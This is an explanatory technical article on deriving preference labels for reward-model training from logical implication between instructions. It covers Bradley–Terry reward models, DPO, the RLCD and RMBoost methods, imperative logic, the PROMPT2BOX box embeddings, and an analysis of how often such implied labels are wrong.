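# Building preference data from logical implication between instructions

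## Preference pairs, reward models and labels without annotators

Preference data for training language models consists of instructions, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text, to move the model towards the responses people want. The labels mostly come from paid annotators or from a second language model acting as a judge, but they can also come from the instructions themselves. If one instruction demands everything that another does and more, a response written for the stricter instruction should satisfy that instruction better than a response written for the looser one. The label then follows from the logical relation between the two instructions, so nobody has to compare the responses.

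The instruction "Write a poem about a cat, with a title in double angular brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas" combines several requirements, called *constraints*. The constraints on the title, sentence count and commas are hard because a program can check them, while the requirement for a poem about a cat is soft because checking it takes judgement. If a model writes two nine-sentence poems titled `<<The Night Shift>>` and only one contains commas, the instruction, the comma-free poem (the *chosen* response) and the other poem (the *rejected* response) make up a *preference pair*.

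Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the one it is paired with, and both may be wrong. If both cat poems had commas, for example, the one with a proper title could still be the chosen one.

### From pairs to a trained model

A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to score single responses. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns the model's representation of an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ into a number, $r(x,y)$. The training data only indicates which of two responses should score higher, not what either score should be, so developers need a formula that links scores to comparisons.

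The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every item in a comparison a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Neural networks output numbers that may be negative, so practitioners write each strength as the exponential of a score. With $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response, that gives

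$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the comma-free poem scores 2 and the other poem scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, because only the gap matters. In *Lecture 2* of an online course, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

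Training then adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction, 0.69 for no gap, and 1.31 for a gap of 1 in the wrong direction. The formula has no term for the label's source or reliability, which makes wrong labels harmful. Each pair pushes the scores with a strength of $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. If a reward model already scores the better poem higher by 1, a correct label pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, while a wrong label pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73.

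This training does not make scores comparable across instructions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting the reward by any amount that depends only on the instruction leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A cat poem that scores 2 may therefore be better work than an essay that scores 5.

The model that writes the responses is the *policy*. In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

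$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it the policy could wander off to strange texts on which the reward model's scores mean little. When people supply the labels, the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

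*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It scores a response as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and puts the difference between the two responses' scores into the loss above. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The derivation needs both responses to answer the same instruction, because otherwise a term that is very hard to compute does not cancel out.

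### Who or what supplies the label

A human annotator reads both responses and picks one, often on a five- or eight-step scale that developers later reduce to better or worse. Lambert estimates that each comparison costs about a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes more than ten dollars. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches.

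Training a reward model on human preferences rests on strong theoretical assumptions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists several, including that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. It traces these assumptions to fields such as control theory, where a goal like minimum energy use has a clear optimum. Human preferences, however, change over time, and a reward model combines those of many people into one function. In practice, annotators also tend to favour long responses and responses that agree with them, and they have to notice details as small as the commas in a poem.

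**A model as judge.** A language model reads both responses and picks one, which costs less than a cent by Lambert's estimate. The practice is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), after 2022 work by Anthropic in which a model chose between responses according to written principles. It assumes that the model ranks responses as people would. Model judges are somewhat inconsistent, and they favour their own writing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that labels from a model are much less noisy than human labels but much more biased. Collecting more labels helps less with bias than with noise, because errors in the same direction do not average out. Lambert still recommends trying AI feedback first, but reports that leading companies continue to treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

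Sometimes a developer can rank two responses by how they were produced. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. An early method called ALMoST put the same question to a strong and a weak model and took the strong model's answer as the better one. Labeling this way takes no work beyond generating the responses, but it assumes that they are as good or bad as their origin suggests, and a strong model sometimes gives a poor answer.

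### RLCD and RMBoost

Two methods turned this last idea into a general recipe. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) produced each pair by giving one model two versions of the same prompt. For example, if someone in a dialogue asked for help with something nasty, a short parenthesis just before the assistant's reply requested a harmless response in one version and a harmful response in the other. *RLCD* labelled the response to the "harmless" version as chosen, without anyone checking it. Yang and colleagues wanted the two versions to differ as much as possible in the attribute at issue and as little as possible in wording, so that the responses would not also differ in irrelevant ways.

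They compared this with a model judge on pairs from Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. A judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt, which are often about equally good, so its label is close to a guess. The contrasting prompts make the responses differ more in quality. This makes the labels more reliable, but it loses the closely matched pairs from which a reward model could learn most.

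With data from the 7-billion-parameter model, human raters preferred the policy trained by RLCD to the one trained on the judge's labels, scoring them 5.62 and 3.38 for harmlessness on an eight-step scale. But on 2,000 comparisons with human labels, RLCD's harmlessness reward model agreed with people only 52.4% of the time, and the judge-trained model 35.6%. Random guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

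Yang and colleagues also had the judge relabel RLCD's response pairs, which isolates the effect of the label. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies on harmlessness. When the 7-billion-parameter model had written and judged the data, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of cases. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it did so in only 54.6%, and on a story-outlining task it preferred the policy trained on the relabelled data by 63.6% to 36.4%. The small model was therefore much better at writing a contrast than at recognising one, but this advantage shrank quickly as the judge improved. Today's judges are far stronger than either LLaMA model, so cleaner labels are a weaker reason to use the method than they were in 2023.

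*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the response to the positive prompt is not guaranteed to be the better one, because models understand instructions imperfectly and sampling is random. It therefore has the model score each pair, which brings back a judge.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the preference label before the second response is written. The model writes one response, the developer chooses whether the second should be better or worse, and the model then writes the second to match. The prompt lists the respects in which the second response should differ. For a summary of an internet post, for example, the prompt might call for worse coverage and accuracy. Because the model starts from the first response, the second can differ in several respects at once and still stay close to it.

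On a question-answering dataset, a small reward model trained only on RMBoost pairs picked the human-preferred response 61.3% of the time. The figure was 60.2% with RLCD pairs, 56.3% with pairs from a model judge, and 63.7% with human-labeled pairs. A mixture of human-labeled and RMBoost pairs did best, at 68.0%. With another reward model, RLCD pairs alone did slightly better than RMBoost pairs alone, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. Synthetic pairs alone generally did worse than human-labeled ones. Producing the question-answering data with GPT-4 cost only about $41 at April 2024 rates.

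Shen and colleagues also used a model judge to filter the finished pairs. It disagreed with the intended label on about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and on fewer than 5% of RLCD's. A disagreement can mean that the second response was not what was intended or that the judge made a mistake, and the filter cannot distinguish the two. Removing the filter lowered accuracy by only about half a point on the question-answering data, which suggests that many of the discarded pairs were fine.

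### What implication adds

In RLCD, the developers decide that harmless responses are better than harmful ones, even if the user's request mentions neither. Implication between instructions is a narrower basis for a label. Suppose "no commas" is removed from the cat instruction. Every response that satisfies the full instruction also satisfies the shortened one, but a poem with commas can satisfy only the shortened one. The full instruction is therefore stricter and implies the shortened one. A model then writes one poem for each instruction. Both poems are attached to the full instruction, and the poem written for it is marked as chosen. The label follows from what the two instructions require, so it is known before either poem is written.

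Lambert gives nearly the same construction. A model gets two requests for a short poem about a goldfish, one with the constraint that each sentence start with the letter g and one without it. The poem written without the constraint opens with "In circles bright", which breaks the constraint at the first word. Lambert adds that the instruction stored with the pair must include the constraint, because otherwise both poems are good answers and the label has no justification. Current methods vary the construction by dropping constraints, altering them, or comparing two instructions for one fixed response.

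The logic applies to the instructions but not to the responses. A model may put a comma in the poem that should have none, or happen to write the other poem without commas. The accuracy of an *implied label*, which is derived from how two instructions are related, therefore still depends on the model that wrote the responses.

"Without human labels" means only that no person looked at the two responses and chose one. People may have shaped everything else. Yang and colleagues started from over 40,000 existing conversations for each of their two dialogue tasks, and wrote the 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness themselves. Shen and colleagues' question-answering prompts include a human-written reference answer and a guideline on what makes an answer good. Their experiments also used GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, to write responses. In the cat poem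 example, whoever typed "no commas" was stating a preference, and the implied label only applies that preference to a pair of poems the person never read.

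## What it means for one instruction to imply another

An instruction's *acceptable set* is the collection of all responses that satisfy it. For the cat instruction, the set holds every possible poem that meets all of its constraints, whether or not anyone ever writes it. If $S(A)$ stands for the acceptable set of instruction $A$, then

$$A \text{ implies } B \iff S(A) \subseteq S(B).$$

Instruction $A$ implies instruction $B$ if every response that is acceptable for $A$ is also acceptable for $B$. If $B$ does not also imply $A$, then $A$ is the *stricter* instruction and $B$ is the *looser* one.

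Adding a constraint $k$ to an instruction keeps only the responses that satisfy both the old instruction and $k$:

$$S(A \text{ and } k) = S(A) \cap S(k) \subseteq S(A).$$

An added constraint can therefore remove responses from the set but never bring new ones in. Two acceptable sets can stand in four relations:

| Relation | Acceptable sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Identical | "A cat poem of fewer than 13 sentences" and "a cat poem of at most 12 sentences" |
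| Containment | One lies inside the other | "A cat poem with no commas" and "a cat poem" |
| Partial overlap | Each has some responses that the other lacks | "A cat poem with no commas" and "a cat poem of fewer than 13 sentences" |
| Disjointness | Nothing in common | "A cat poem of fewer than 13 sentences" and "a cat poem of more than 20 sentences" |

Equivalent instructions imply each other, and containment gives implication in one direction. Partial overlap and disjointness normally give none.

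The exception is an instruction that contradicts itself. No text satisfies "write a cat poem with no commas and exactly three commas", so the acceptable set is empty. The empty set is a subset of every other set, so this instruction implies every other instruction, including "write a tax return". Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, likewise accepts that a command nobody can obey entails every other command. Developers who combine constraints at random need to screen out such instructions because their implications, though valid, are useless.

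### Why comparing constraint lists is not enough

If one instruction's list of constraints includes all of another's, the first instruction implies the second. But an instruction can also imply another without including its constraints. For example, every description under 100 words is also under 200, so "describe this lamp in under 100 words" implies "describe this lamp in under 200 words", although neither list contains the other's word limit. Likewise, "write a sonnet" implies "write a poem", although they share only the words "write a". A developer who stores instructions as lists of constraints and tests for implication by checking whether one list includes the other will therefore miss many cases.

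Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, solve this on paper by changing what goes on the list. They define $C(A)$ as every constraint that holds for all acceptable responses to $A$, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The list for the 100-word instruction then includes "under 200 words", along with "under 150 words" and many others. With complete lists, the two ways of defining implication agree:

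$$C(A) \supseteq C(B) \iff S(A) \subseteq S(B).$$

To see why, suppose that $S(A)$ lies inside $S(B)$, and pick any constraint on $B$'s list. Every response in $S(B)$ satisfies it, so every response in $S(A)$ does too, which puts the constraint on $A$'s list. Conversely, suppose that $A$'s list includes all of $B$'s. Then any response acceptable for $A$ satisfies everything on $B$'s list, so it is acceptable for $B$ as long as $B$'s list is complete.

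Nobody can write such lists, as Bhuiya and colleagues acknowledge, so they use the rule of thumb that $A$ implies $B$ if one can rewrite $A$ as $B$ plus something extra. For example, a request for a short story about a robot's adventure becomes "write a short adventure story" plus "make the story about a robot".

### Entailment, similarity, length, difficulty and specificity

Instruction $A$ implies instruction $B$ exactly when every possible response that satisfies $A$ also satisfies $B$. This resembles *entailment* between statements. "This poem is about a cat and has no commas" entails "this poem is about a cat", because the first cannot be true unless the second is. Instructions are neither true nor false, so the entailment runs from the statement "this response satisfies $A$" to the statement "this response satisfies $B$".

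Similarity of topic is a poor guide to implication because it is symmetric, and implication often isn't. A request for a cat poem without commas implies a request for a cat poem, but not the reverse. Many pairs of instructions are also similar in topic even though neither implies the other, such as a request for a cat poem in fewer than 13 sentences and a request for one in more than 20.

Length is also an unreliable guide to which instruction implies the other. For example, "write a sonnet" implies the much longer "write a poem of whatever kind you like, at any length and on any subject that interests you".

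A stricter instruction is often harder to follow because fewer responses satisfy it, but this isn't always true. For example, "Reply with the number 12,345" implies "reply with a number whose square is 152,399,025". The stricter instruction only requires copying, while the looser one requires finding a square root.

*Specificity* is the concept closest to implication. Bhuiya and colleagues define it in their main text as the number of constraints in an instruction, stated or unstated. A count can rank any two instructions, even unrelated ones. An example in their guide for annotators compares naming the three primary colours of light with writing four descriptions of a painting with a mountain, a blue sky and a tree. The painting task is meant to be the more specific one, but it does not imply the colour task, and no sensible response satisfies both.

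People also find it hard to agree on such counts. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of instructions, judging whether one was more, less or equally specific. Any two annotators agreed 45.3% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. Many pairs had no common base instruction, and Bhuiya and colleagues mention that annotators could reasonably disagree about whether "article" is more specific than "essay". The disagreements were mostly mild, and the annotators split evenly between "more specific" and "less specific" on only one pair.

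### A logic for commands

Philosophers asked what it means for one command to follow from another long before language models existed. Suppose a restaurant tells people to stay out unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. It seems to follow that a properly dressed person without a reservation should stay out. But logic traditionally explains "follows from" in terms of truth, and commands cannot be true. This difficulty is called *Jørgensen's dilemma*, after the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who doubted that a logic of commands was possible.

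Hofstadter and McKinsey (1939), in *On the Logic of Imperatives*, replied that people already combine commands, as in "Close the door, and open the window!", so rules for these combinations should be possible. They considered only *fiats*, commands such as "Let there be light!" that do not specify who should carry them out. Constraints on a text are much like fiats, because a poem satisfies "no commas" whether its writer avoided commas on purpose or never needed one.

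Their test uses satisfaction in place of truth. As Vranas (2010) presents it in *Imperatives, Logic of*, an inference from one command to another is valid exactly when satisfying the premise guarantees satisfying the conclusion. Applying this test to instructions and responses gives the definition of implication above.

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised the best-known objection in 1941. By this test, "post the letter" implies "post the letter or burn it", because anyone who posts the letter has done one of the two. Ross thought this inference was obviously invalid. Danielsson (2008) points out in *Alf Ross igen* that the logic of obligation G. H. von Wright proposed in 1951 relies on a principle that allows the same inference for duties, and that little of that logic remains without the principle.

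Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, defended the inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it". Price (2014) recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* that Bernard Williams objected that the second command presupposes that the hearer may do either. Hare answered that this permission is only something people normally read into the words, and that the original command to post the letter cancels it.

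Vranas thinks both sides have a point, because "follows from" can have a weak and a strong sense. Suppose someone has promised to post the letter. They can't post it without satisfying "post the letter or burn it", so the disjunctive command follows in the weak sense. It would follow in the strong sense only if the promise equally supported every way of satisfying it, but the promise supports posting over burning. Vranas (2011) proves that, for commands without conditions, weak validity amounts to the satisfaction test, while strong validity normally requires the two commands to be the same. Implication between instructions is therefore implication in the weak sense.

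Kit Fine changed the test to consider only actions that comply exactly with a command, with nothing irrelevant included. For an inference to hold, every way of complying with the conclusion must also be part of some way of complying with the premise. Burning the letter complies with "post the letter or burn it" but is not part of posting it, so "post the letter" does not imply "post the letter or burn it". Fine's *Compliance and Command III* extends the approach to conditional commands. In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin credits the approach with an elegant solution to Ross's puzzle but offers counterexamples to its treatment of commands joined by "and".

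Fine's test would probably be too demanding for building preference data. It would seem to reject the useful implication from "under 100 words" to "under 200 words", because a 150-word description of a lamp complies with the second instruction but is no part of complying with the first. Ross's example sounds absurd because the looser command allows things the stricter one forbids, but someone building preference data needs such things as rejected responses.

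The paradox shows that a response can satisfy an implied instruction without serving the person who gave the original one. For example, the full cat instruction implies "write a poem about a cat". An untitled 40-sentence poem full of commas satisfies this implied instruction, but it would annoy the person who gave the full instruction.

Dropping a requirement can also be dangerous. Price discusses an example from Bob Hale, in which "light the fuse and step back three paces" implies "light the fuse". Someone might give the full command but refuse to give the shorter one, for fear that the hearer will forget to step back. Similarly, "explain how to clean mould with bleach, and warn against mixing it with ammonia" implies the same request without the warning. An answer that leaves out the warning could fully satisfy the shorter request and get somebody hurt.

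### Conditions, vague words and unstated defaults

The satisfaction test fails when an instruction applies only under some condition. Vranas (2010) imagines a graduate admissions page that tells people to apply if they score at least 600 on a test. It should follow that people who score at least 700 are to apply. But the test rejects this inference, because someone who scores 650 and applies satisfies the 600 rule without satisfying the 700 rule, which doesn't apply to them. The test also wrongly accepts the inference from the 600 rule to a rule that people who score at least 500 should apply. Anyone who satisfies the 600 rule also satisfies the 500 rule, but the 600 rule doesn't apply to someone who scores 550.

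The remedy is to count a response as acceptable if it does not violate the instruction. Under "if the poem mentions rain, use no commas", a poem that doesn't mention rain is acceptable however many commas it has. "Use no commas" then implies the conditional instruction, as it should. Oddly, "write a poem" also implies "if you do not write a poem, write an insult", because every poem leaves the condition unmet. Vranas gives a grimmer example of the same problem.

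Some conditions depend on the conversation rather than the response. Adding "if the user writes in French, answer in French" makes an instruction stricter for a French message and changes nothing for an English one. Two instructions can be equivalent in one conversation and not in another, so a developer has to check implication against the specific conversation.

One instruction can imply another even if both contain a vague constraint such as "short", as long as the constraint sets the same limit in both. For example, "write a short cat poem with no commas" implies "write a short cat poem". The implication can fail when another word changes the limit. A short epic poem may run to 2,000 lines, which is too long for a short poem. "Write a short epic poem" therefore does not imply "write a short poem", even though the two instructions differ only by the word "epic".

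Vranas (2011) opens with an exam of six questions and three rules. Candidates must answer exactly three questions, must not answer both 3 and 5, and must answer at least one even-numbered question. There are 20 ways to choose three questions, and 16 of them don't include both 3 and 5. All 16 include an even-numbered question, so the third rule is redundant because it excludes no choice that the first two allow.

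Redundancy also provides a test for implication, because $A$ implies $B$ exactly when adding $B$ to $A$ changes nothing, that is, when $S(A) \cap S(B) = S(A)$. A longer instruction therefore may not be stricter. For example, adding "no commas" to "no punctuation" produces an equivalent instruction, which gives no reason to prefer one response to another.

Most people who type "write a poem about a cat" in English expect a poem in English. If that expectation is part of the instruction, then "write a poem about a cat in French" does not imply the shorter instruction, because a French poem would not satisfy it. The proof that constraints only shrink the set of acceptable responses is still correct, but adding words to an instruction does not always add a constraint. Here, "in French" replaces a default. Before relying on an implication, a developer has to decide whether the looser instruction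 means what its words literally allow or what its writer would expect.

### Finding implications in practice

The most dependable method is to construct instructions from a list of constraints, so that the list determines which instructions imply others. Bhuiya and colleagues did this with SURI, a dataset that gives each text a main goal and about ten constraints on style and content. They combined the goal with different selections of constraints. If one selection includes another, the fuller instruction implies the shorter one. If each selection has a constraint that the other lacks, they treated the instructions as siblings, meaning that neither implies the other. This last step is somewhat risky because comparing lists cannot detect implications between different constraints, such as a 100-word limit implying a 200-word limit.

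A language model can also rewrite an instruction to make it more general. Bhuiya and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept English instructions of 8 to 150 words from single-turn conversations, removed near-duplicates, and asked GPT-4.1 to generalise each instruction step by step. This produced 20,000 groups of 4 to 10 levels each. In the example they gave the model, a request for a C++ program that checks whether a country borders the Mediterranean ends up as a request for code that performs a task. They also asked for versions of similar or slightly shorter length, which makes length a weaker clue to their order.

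Rewriting works for prompts that haven't been split into constraints. But the model may swap one requirement for another instead of only relaxing the instruction. Bhuiya and colleagues used a more careful method for a different part of the data. They had GPT-4.1 choose, from existing candidates, an instruction that was more general in at least one respect, no more specific in any, and still about the same kind of task.

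A third option is to train a model on examples like these to estimate whether a new pair of instructions has this relation.

### PROMPT2BOX

Software that compares texts usually turns each one into a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions. Texts on similar topics land close together. But the distance between two points is the same in both directions, so it cannot express that every cat poem without commas is a cat poem but not the reverse. PROMPT2BOX instead turns each instruction into a box, whose position represents the topic and whose size represents how much the instruction allows. A stricter instruction should get a smaller box inside the looser one's box.

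The encoder starts from MPNet, an existing text model, and adds two small networks that increase its size by about 2%. One network outputs the centre of the box and the other its width in each dimension. The containment score is the share of $A$'s box that lies inside $B$'s:

$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{\text{volume of overlap between } A\text{'s box and } B\text{'s box}}{\text{volume of } A\text{'s box}}.$$

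Suppose "a cat poem" has a two-dimensional box of 4 by 3, and "a cat poem with no commas" has a 2 by 1 box wholly inside it. The score from the stricter instruction to the looser one is $2/2 = 1$, and the score in the other direction is $2/12$, or about 0.17. If half of the small box were outside the large one, the score from stricter to looser would drop to 0.5.

Boxes with hard edges are difficult to train because when two boxes do not touch, their overlap is zero, and moving one slightly leaves it at zero. The overlap then provides no gradient to show which way to move the box, so Bhuiya and colleagues used an existing technique that softens the edges.

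They trained the encoder on 203,138 samples:

- 50,000 pairs of an instruction and its response from the Infinity Instruct dataset, which taught it to make related texts overlap
- 50,000 samples built from SURI's constraints, including siblings as examples of non-implication
- 50,000 samples from the WildChat rewrites
- 50,000 samples from MultiNLI, a dataset of statements with labels for entailment, contradiction or neither
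- 3,138 links between Infinity Instruct prompts and the most specific WildChat rewrite that each one implies

Bhuiya and colleagues compared the result with a vector model trained from the same starting point, which could represent implication only as similarity. They also tried a *hyperbolic* model, which places instructions in a curved space.

| Test | Boxes | Vectors | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
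| Finding a stricter version of an instruction (FollowBench, 688 queries) | 73.8% | 64.0% | 65.9% |
| Telling implied instructions from others (SURI, held-out examples) | 86.8% | 72.5% | 97.8% |
| Correlation with similarity ratings (STS-B) | 0.760 | 0.835 | 0.820 |

Boxes were clearly better than vectors at capturing implication but somewhat worse at capturing similarity. The hyperbolic model did best on the SURI examples, where it only had to compare a few instructions, but fell behind when it had to search a whole collection. Removing the small set of links changed the box model's results considerably, raising its score on FollowBench to 77.5% but lowering its correlation with similarity ratings to 0.661.

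Even so, the box model failed on about a quarter of the FollowBench queries. It might help a developer find candidate pairs in a large collection of prompts, but someone would still have to check them before deriving labels.

**Predicting response quality.** Bhuiya and colleagues used the boxes to find out where language models do badly, not to build preference pairs. In one test, they predicted the quality of a model's response to an instruction by averaging the scores of its responses to the five nearest instructions, using scored responses from 17 models in UltraFeedback. They report an average error of 1.61 with vectors and 1.53 with boxes. However, their separate figures for the 17 models average 1.55 for the full box model and 1.53 for a box model trained without any implication data, so training on implication data does not seem to explain the improvement on this task.

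They also tested whether the volume of a box measures specificity. They plotted response scores against volume and fitted an S-shaped curve, then did the same with instruction length. Scores lay 45% closer to the curve with volume than with length on UltraFeedback, and 18% closer on a second dataset, where length did better for three of the 16 models. This is limited evidence that volume measures specificity, because it shows only that volume is related to scores, and an instruction can get low scores for being difficult without being specific.

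Boxes can help developers locate a model's weaknesses more precisely than vectors. Suppose a model writes good romantic stories but bad romantic adventure stories about robots. Vectors place these requests close together because the topics are similar, so a developer who averages the scores of nearby requests might conclude that the model is bad at romance. With boxes, the developer can instead group the robot request with other requests for robot adventures and see that the model writes those badly.

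To test this at scale, Bhuiya and colleagues took 500 UltraFeedback instructions for each of the 17 models and merged them step by step into larger groups. They counted a group as a weakness if its average score fell in roughly the bottom quarter. Boxes produced 7.7% more such groups than vectors, and 13.5% more when the count gave extra weight to large groups. By the weighted count, the gain was 63% for LLaMA-2-70B and 51% for GPT-4, but boxes did worse than vectors for four models, including StarChat, where the loss was 30%.

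The merging also produces a tree, in which more specific instructions should sit deeper. GPT-5.1-mini's judgements of which instruction was more specific matched the box tree's order 68.3% of the time and the vector tree's order 52.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Human judgements matched the box tree 66.2% of the time and the vector tree 37.2%. GPT-5.1-mini agreed with the human judgements only 56.3% of the time, so the human comparison is the better evidence, although it covers only 50 pairs.

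No experts checked whether the low-scoring groups were real weaknesses, because Bhuiya and colleagues considered such a study too expensive and relied on the counts. They also drew the boxes in two dimensions to compare LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model did better across most of the map but still did badly on a region of mainly multilingual prompts. It also failed on small, isolated boxes inside areas where it otherwise did well. These were highly specific instructions, and the smaller model failed on some of them too.

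## When an implication justifies a preference

An implication relates two instructions, while a preference label ranks two responses. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, and only part of it is logic. Suppose a model wrote the chosen poem for "write a cat poem with no commas" and the rejected one for "write a cat poem". The argument for this label has four premises:

1. The stricter instruction implies the looser one, and the looser one does not imply the stricter.
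2. The poem written for the stricter instruction satisfies the extra constraint, and the other poem does not.
3. The poems are otherwise about equally good.
4. The person who gave the stricter instruction wants the constraint met.

If all four are true, the comma-free poem gives that person everything the other poem does, plus one more thing they asked for, so it is the better response for them. A program can count the commas, but it takes evidence about people to know whether the poems are equally good and whether anyone minds commas.

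### What goes wrong when a premise is false

"A cat poem of exactly 12 sentences" is a stricter instruction than "a cat poem of at most 12 sentences". Suppose a developer gets this backwards, and the model writes 12 sentences for the first instruction and 8 for the second. Both poems satisfy "at most 12 sentences", so nothing justifies marking the 8-sentence poem as chosen. Many such pairs would train a reward model to score shorter poems higher for no reason.

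Partial overlap is less of a problem. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, check which of two instructions each response satisfies, then build pairs in which the chosen response satisfies the instruction stored with the pair and the rejected response satisfies only the other. For example, the two instructions might be "a cat poem with no commas" and "a cat poem of fewer than 13 sentences". A comma-free poem of 20 sentences is better than a 10-sentence poem with commas under the first instruction, but worse under the second. Relations other than implication can therefore justify a label. The advantage of implication is that the chosen response satisfies both instructions, so the rejected one isn't better on anything either instruction asks for.

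The second premise fails if the chosen poem has a comma or the rejected one has none. If both happen, the label is backwards. In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the looser instruction by dropping constraints, and write that this ensures the rejected response deviates from the original instruction. They remove pairs with identical responses, but two different poems can both be free of commas.

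The third premise fails if the model avoids commas by writing "The cat sat. The cat slept. The cat ate." and the other poem is lovely apart from one comma, because many readers would prefer the poem with the comma. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that two small models obeyed a ban on commas in 99.2% and 97.5% of their responses, and that quality collapsed among responses that obeyed such bans.

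The fourth premise refers to a person who may not exist. A script might pick "no commas" at random from a list and add it to someone's request for a poem. The label then correctly records what the new instruction requires, but nobody wanted a poem without commas. A person who did type "no commas" may have meant only the title, perhaps because it will become a file name.

### The label holds only under the stricter instruction

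Acceptable sets explain Lambert's advice to store the constraint with the pair. If $A$ is the stricter instruction and $B$ the looser one, then by the second premise the chosen poem is in $S(A)$ and the rejected poem is not. Assuming the model obeyed $B$, both poems are in $S(B)$, so there is no logical basis for ranking them under $B$.

The same two instructions can't produce a label for $B$. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a rejected response for "write a cat poem" would have to satisfy "write a cat poem with no commas" without being a cat poem, which is impossible. Two instructions that overlap or are disjoint can each supply rejected responses for the other, but when one contains the other, only the broader instruction can supply them.

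The looser instruction, which asks for any cat poem, doesn't determine which of the two poems is better, though the person who gave it may well like one more for reasons it doesn't mention. A developer who stores the pair with that instruction anyway teaches the reward model that commas make cat poems worse in general, and a policy trained on its scores would start avoiding commas for people who never asked it to.

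### How many labels are wrong

Let $p$ be the probability that the response written for the stricter instruction satisfies the extra constraint, and $q$ the probability that the other response satisfies it by chance. If the two are independent, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{label right}) &= p(1-q),\\
P(\text{tie}) &= pq + (1-p)(1-q),\\
P(\text{label reversed}) &= (1-p)q.
\end{aligned}
$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, 56% of the labels are right, 38% are ties and 6% are reversed. A developer who knew only that the model obeys the constraint 80% of the time might expect many more of the labels to be right.

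Ties can harm training because the loss still pushes the two poems' scores apart, based on whatever else differs between them. If those differences are random, the pushes roughly cancel over many pairs. But if asking for no commas also makes poems shorter, the reward model learns from the ties to prefer short poems.

Using a model that follows constraints more reliably does little to reduce ties. Raising $p$ to 0.99 cuts reversals to 0.3%, but 30% of the pairs are still ties because the other poem satisfies the constraint 30% of the time. In the *One Token Away from Collapse* tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed a ban on semicolons every time. If 90% of ordinary cat poems have no semicolons anyway, 90% of the pairs would still be ties.

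Constraints that ordinary responses rarely satisfy are therefore better, but they can also be hard for a model to obey. The same Llama model obeyed a ban on colons only 65.8% of the time, because it habitually writes headings such as "Step 1:". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds a similar pattern for forbidden words across 40,000 samples. On the curve fitted to these samples, the chance of a violation rises from about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used to about 45% for one it would almost certainly have used.

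This means that $p$ and $q$ rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, so treating them as independent is a simplification. Suppose half of the prompts have $p = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, and the other half have $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.1$. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.3, but now 52% of the labels are right, 46% are ties and 2% are reversed. There are fewer reversals than under independence, but more ties, which carry no information about the constraint.

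A perfect verifier removes all of this error. The developer checks both poems for commas and keeps the pair only if the chosen poem has none and the rejected poem has some. With the original numbers, this keeps 56 of every 100 pairs, so 1,000 good pairs take about 1,790 attempts. The developer could also swap the labels on the 6 reversed pairs and keep 62. But then the label comes from the verifier, and the implication only makes it likely that the two poems differ in the right way. Real verifiers make mistakes, especially on soft constraints, and even a perfect comma counter can't show whether the poems are equally good or whether anyone cares about commas.

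### Dominance and incomparable pairs

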